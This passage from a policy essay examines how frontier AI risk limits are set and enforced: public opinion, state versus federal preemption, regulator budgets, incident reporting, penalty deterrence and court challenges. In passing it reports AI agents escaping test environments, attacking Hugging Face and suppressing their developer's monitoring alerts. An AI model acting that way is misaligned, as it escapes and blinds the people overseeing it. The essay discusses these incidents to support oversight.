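These answers are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than they are getting. They don't show how much risk people would accept, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or none at all.

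Experts also favour outside checks. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 did. Almost all of them (98%) at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. A specialist could support audits and still want the developer to decide how much risk to take.

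Laypeople can rank risks differently from experts because they consider more than deaths. This weakens a common objection to giving the public more say, that voters misjudge technical risks. In research that Slovic summarised in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. Laypeople could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk included other things, such as whether an accident could be catastrophic and whether people had chosen to be exposed.

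Some of that disagreement was therefore about values, on which experts have no special authority. They also have less of an advantage on the facts for frontier AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes and their estimates differ greatly. It still makes sense to leave the estimates to specialists, since most voters couldn't say whether a sandbox would contain a model, but the case for letting specialists decide how much risk is acceptable is much weaker.

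A citizens' assembly might produce better-informed answers than a poll, because its members, chosen by lot, hear from experts and discuss the evidence before making recommendations. In early 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. In Britain, the 11-member People's Panel on AI followed the events around the government's AI safety summit in 2023 and called for a global governing body. Both groups considered AI broadly, and neither set a limit on catastrophic risk. They showed that ordinary people will take the subject seriously, but not whether people could agree on a limit.

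### State and federal authority

Even if elected representatives set the risk tolerance, someone must still decide whether California's legislature or Congress should do it. Congress can preempt state law in two main ways. It can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to restrain those laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The order called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", according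 to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

The order can't cancel a state law by itself, as Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler heads the privacy group EPIC and opposes the order, but he is right, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override a state statute. The order can still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a notice-based one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department (*EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In March 2026, six Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order (*Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, Maui Now, 2026).

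In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a discussion draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that this would turn a floor into a ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

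The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had a narrower clause with no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets. States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

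The bill would have ended state duties as soon as it became law, but it would have given developers up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the licensed verifiers could have taken much longer to put in place. During that year, neither California under SB 53 nor any federal official under the new act could have penalised a developer for breaking its safety framework.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary in which a federal minimum replaces this clause. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override weaker laws. She has not released the full text, and somebody will have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose a state law requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours but covers only those that injure someone, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers many more. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower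 scope, so a court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

The industry wants one national rule. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The burden may be real for AI products in general, but it is a weaker argument for preempting frontier safety laws, because the three state laws are much alike and spare small companies most duties.

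Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a different division of work to the same panel, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handling matters such as fraud and children's safety. This has some logic, because people in Ohio would be exposed to a dangerous model trained in California but can't vote for California's legislature. A federal minimum standard would protect them if California's rules were too weak. If California's rules were very strict, its voters could delay a model that people in Ohio wanted, since a developer can't easily make its training safer in one state only. A federal limit on how strict state rules can be would prevent that, but a national majority could then expose Californians to a danger they had voted against.

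### People outside the United States

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and most of them can't vote there. An American model can still harm them, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed. If voting is what justifies imposing a risk on people who haven't consented, it doesn't justify imposing that risk on people who can't vote.

One answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle, applied strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. It has the same defect as requiring universal consent. Governments routinely make decisions that affect foreigners slightly without giving them a say, but a chance of killing millions of people abroad is a serious effect.

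Foreign governments can only partly protect their citizens, because they can regulate their own markets but not what an American company trains in the United States. A treaty could give them a say over that training, but only if the US government agreed to it.

American policy can also leave people abroad with the danger but not the benefits. If Anthropic had been able to apply June's export order on Fable 5 only to foreigners, people abroad would have lost access while Americans could still have used the model to attack them. That outcome would be hard to defend under Hansson's condition, even though the order might have prevented some attacks by foreigners.

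Congress could give people abroad some protection without giving them a vote by telling verifiers to count foreign deaths the same as American deaths. For the model with $50 billion in benefits, this would lower the allowed risk of human extinction from about 1 in 68,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million.

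## Can regulators enforce the rules?

A rule on how to count foreign deaths, like any other rule for developers, protects people only if somebody enforces it. A regulator has to learn of a breach, get access to the evidence, judge it correctly, impose a penalty and defend it in court. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of breaches would lead to a penalty that held up in court.

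### The agencies

CAISI, the US federal testing body, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with about eight times CAISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times.

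| | Yearly budget | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million | Probably a few dozen | Tests models if developers agree; can't penalise anyone |
| AISI (UK) | Roughly $60 million to $80 million | More than three times CAISI's | Tests models if developers agree; can't penalise anyone |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, not all on enforcement | Can demand information, test models, require changes and fine developers |
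| California attorney general | Part of the state Justice Department's budget | Eight lawyers named on the OpenAI complaint, besides the attorney general | Can issue subpoenas and sue |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Just under $1 billion | Between 2,500 and 3,000 | Can license, inspect, fine and shut down reactors |
| FAA safety office (US) | About $1.8 billion | Over 7,000 | Can certify, inspect, fine and ground aircraft |

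The figures for the nuclear and aviation regulators are approximate and come from recent years. Both regulators oversee far more sites and products than an AI regulator would, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's spending still works out to roughly $10 million for each of the country's 95 power reactors. Some of that goes to other work, such as overseeing medical uses of radiation. CAISI has about the same amount for the whole frontier AI industry.

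CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration removed one director in April 2026, days after his appointment, and his successor left after about three months. The administration has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News adds that some critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect closer ties to the president to bring more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June, so the public can't judge what the president does with the findings.

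### Learning of a breach

So far, regulators have mostly heard about incidents from companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI later told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

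An inspector with full access to the records could still miss such cases. Suppose a developer does a billion test and training runs a year, and 80 of them contain an incident. If the inspector reads a million runs chosen at random, she has about an 8% chance of seeing any of the 80. She would do better to search all the records with software or start from the alerts raised by the company's own monitoring, although OpenAI's agents have been able to suppress such alerts.

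Compulsory incident reports shift this work to the developer, but legislators have to define what counts as an incident. Khan points to a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents the law covers. OpenAI's June proposal would require reports only on incidents involving "deployed models", which could exclude the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Khan also notes that developers can't see what happens to copies of a model they have published for anyone to download, so they have nothing to report.

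Under a reporting duty, the penalty for hiding an incident also needs to exceed what a company would lose by reporting it. If reporting an incident would delay a product by a month and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, an unscrupulous company will hide it unless it expects someone else to report it.

Employees are the most likely to report violations to regulators. The EU's AI Office lets them report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Its general complaints tool is less useful here because it requires a name and doesn't cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a violation would have to rely on the state's general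 whistleblower law. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office.

Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Copying that scheme would achieve little under SB 53, which caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, less than many frontier AI engineers earn in a year, and an engineer who reports her employer may never work in the industry again.

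### Getting access

Once a regulator suspects a breach, it needs records that the developer holds. The EU has the clearest powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

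California can issue subpoenas, but a company can contest them or answer slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, and KPBS reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can order a company to comply, but that can take months, and by then the company may have retrained or deleted the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records after an incident, including the model's weights, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

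CAISI and AISI get access only because developers agree to it. Voluntary access has worked reasonably well for finding flaws that developers want to fix, but it is a poor basis for enforcement because a company could withdraw when it expected the findings to hurt its business.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to regulate. They have no customers to complain about them, and the law may not cover them. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The most likely reading is that a developer that sells a model is answerable for how it was built, while a research model that never goes on sale may stay outside the law. The Commission would have had grounds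 to intervene in the Hugging Face case because GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack.

ARI would let an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure trigger an extra examination, which could cover models used only internally. Congress could go further and copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants. Stationing ten inspectors at each of five developers would cost $15 million a year, at a full cost of $300,000 per inspector. That is one and a half times CAISI's budget, but small for a federal programme.

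### Judging the evidence

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), the company denied this. It read its framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could. A state lawyer would have to interpret an ambiguous document and then decide how independently the model could work, so even checking compliance, usually the easier task, can require technical skill.

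People with that skill are expensive to hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Khan points out that special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. If each person cost $300,000 including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A budget of $100 million would pay for more than 300.

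California and the EU are bringing in experts. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in late 2025 to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The EU's AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

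Staffing matters even more if the law lets developers release a model when the evaluator misses a deadline, as OpenAI has proposed. Suppose developers release 30 covered models a year, spread evenly, and CAISI has three teams that can each evaluate eight a year. CAISI can evaluate 24 in time, and the other six are released without evaluation. If Congress or the president then cuts one team, that number rises to 14, nearly half of the models, without any change to the law. An administration that disliked the evaluations could weaken them by leaving posts empty. If developers had to wait for the evaluation instead, the same cut would delay releases and give developers a reason to lobby for more evaluators.

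The British institute's work is good evidence against some critics' stronger claim that governments can't keep up with AI at all. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These models were among the most capable in the world, and AISI, which had early access, found the weaknesses before or around their release.

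The comparison also suggests that CAISI lacks influence more than talent. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and CAISI apparently tested Fable days before the June export order. Its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision because nobody in government had to consider them. In a longer precedent from the drug industry, the FDA reviewed medicines faster once fees let it hire more staff. However, AISI has not had to prove a case against a developer that withheld evidence, and finding a flaw is easier than certifying that a model has none.

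### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

In late August, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers, including makers of some of the world's most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and a second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The first set followed incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, according to etailment, which quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it was high time developers got their most advanced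 models under control. By mid-October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 reports that some of the companies were Chinese, so the Commission isn't pursuing only American firms.

An EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The European Commission immediately used a different law to question Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such systems (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

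The Commission has not announced a fine or a finding of breach against a frontier developer under the AI Act. Four months is too short a time to judge its enforcement. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies, came 13 months after the main duties began. Companies also have more time to comply for the many models they put on the market before August 2025.

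Political pressure could slow the Commission further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of consequences. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

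### Enforcement in the states

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex or the summer's incidents. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair competition law. That law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state can in principle cite a breach of another statute to support its case. New York and Illinois can't enforce their frontier laws yet.

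California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. Two OpenAI entities are defendants. Their combined penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading safety promise. Judges have considerable discretion over this count. A court order would probably matter more to the public than the penalty. The state wants one that requires OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

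*Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025), which discussed an early version of New York's act, predicted that short-staffed attorneys general would pursue small developers because large ones have better lawyers. Events so far don't support that prediction. California sued one of the largest developers, and the Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. States can also share the work, as a coalition of attorneys general did in August when it demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

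### How large a penalty has to be

Frazier also warned that a large developer might treat fines as a cost of doing business. This is a serious problem for most American proposals. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty, for example, is $1 million a day, or $7 million a week. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure. If it is right, the company takes in about $1.35 billion a week, and the maximum penalty would be about 0.5% of its revenue.

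Revenue is not the right comparison, however, because most of it would come in whether or not the company broke the law. What matters is the gain from the breach. Suppose that skipping a required safeguard lets OpenAI release a model one week early. The model adds 10% to weekly revenue, or $135 million, and 40% of that remains after computing and other costs. The gain *G* is $54 million. If *F* is the penalty and *p* the chance that the company has to pay it, the breach is profitable when

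*G* > *p* × *F*.

The penalty deters the company only if *p* is greater than *G* / *F*.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Penalty for one week | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | Can't deter |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day | $7 million | Can't deter |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | $14 million | Can't deter |
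| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | $20 million a day | $140 million | 39% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | $2.1 billion | 2.6% |

In the three cases marked "can't deter", the company would gain more than it paid even if it were certain to be caught. The EU fine is more than a week's revenue. A 20% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $420 million, almost eight times the gain.

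The difference is probably smaller in practice. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and an EU fine of a tenth of the maximum would deter only if the chance of paying it were above 26%. The AI Act also bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a company growing this fast would be well below $70 billion. American penalties can also add up. If the government counted 20 skipped tests as 20 separate violations, the FRONTIER Act's weekly penalty would rise from $7 million to $140 million. If a breach lasted 100 days before anyone noticed, a penalty of $1 million a day would reach $100 million even for a single violation, although a longer breach might also earn the company more.

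A developer can also have high revenue and still spend more than it earns. It would then have to pay a $2.1 billion fine with investors' money, and its executives might fear that more than the table suggests. They might fear bad publicity or the loss of customers as well.

A small fine can still be effective if the regulator can also order the company to stop. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it about $270 million a week. The loss would continue until the company complied, whereas a fine for a past breach doesn't change what it earns from the model afterwards.

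### Surviving in court

A developer facing a large penalty or a costly order will usually challenge it in court. In the United States, the most important recent change to how courts decide such challenges is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

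This could matter a great deal for AI because the bills use terms that have no settled meaning. For example, the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". The Commerce Department might decide that the term covers agents that had left their sandbox but would still have obeyed a shutdown command. A court would probably have accepted that reading in the past, but now a judge with no background in AI could reject it. Frazier worries that state judges rarely get training in such technical subjects and that their first decisions, which may be mistaken, will guide later courts.

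After *Loper Bright*, courts still generally uphold an agency's factual findings if it has gathered good evidence and explained its reasoning. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That decision still stands, and assessing whether a safeguard will contain a model seems to be that kind of prediction. But an agency without enough staff to gather the evidence or answer the developer's experts would benefit less from this deference.

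Congress can reduce the uncertainty by defining the main terms or by expressly authorising an agency to define them. *Loper Bright* allows such delegation, and courts then check only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Congress should also decide where penalty cases begin. In another 2024 decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC must bring fraud cases seeking civil penalties before a jury instead of its own judges. If the same rule applied to AI penalties, a jury might have to decide whether a safety framework was adequate.

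Developers can also challenge the statute itself in court. xAI asked a federal court to stop California's attorney general from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they moderated controversial content, because it probably compelled them to speak on disputed political subjects. Safety framework requirements are less vulnerable to that argument, since test results and safeguards are mostly matters of fact, but a developer could still raise it to gain time.

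European cases can last even longer. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the chip market, and after 13 years of litigation the EU's General Court annulled the fine. By the time a similar AI case ended, the model in dispute would probably have been obsolete for a decade. But an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision. A developer ordered to restrict a model would have to comply during its appeal unless a judge suspended the order.
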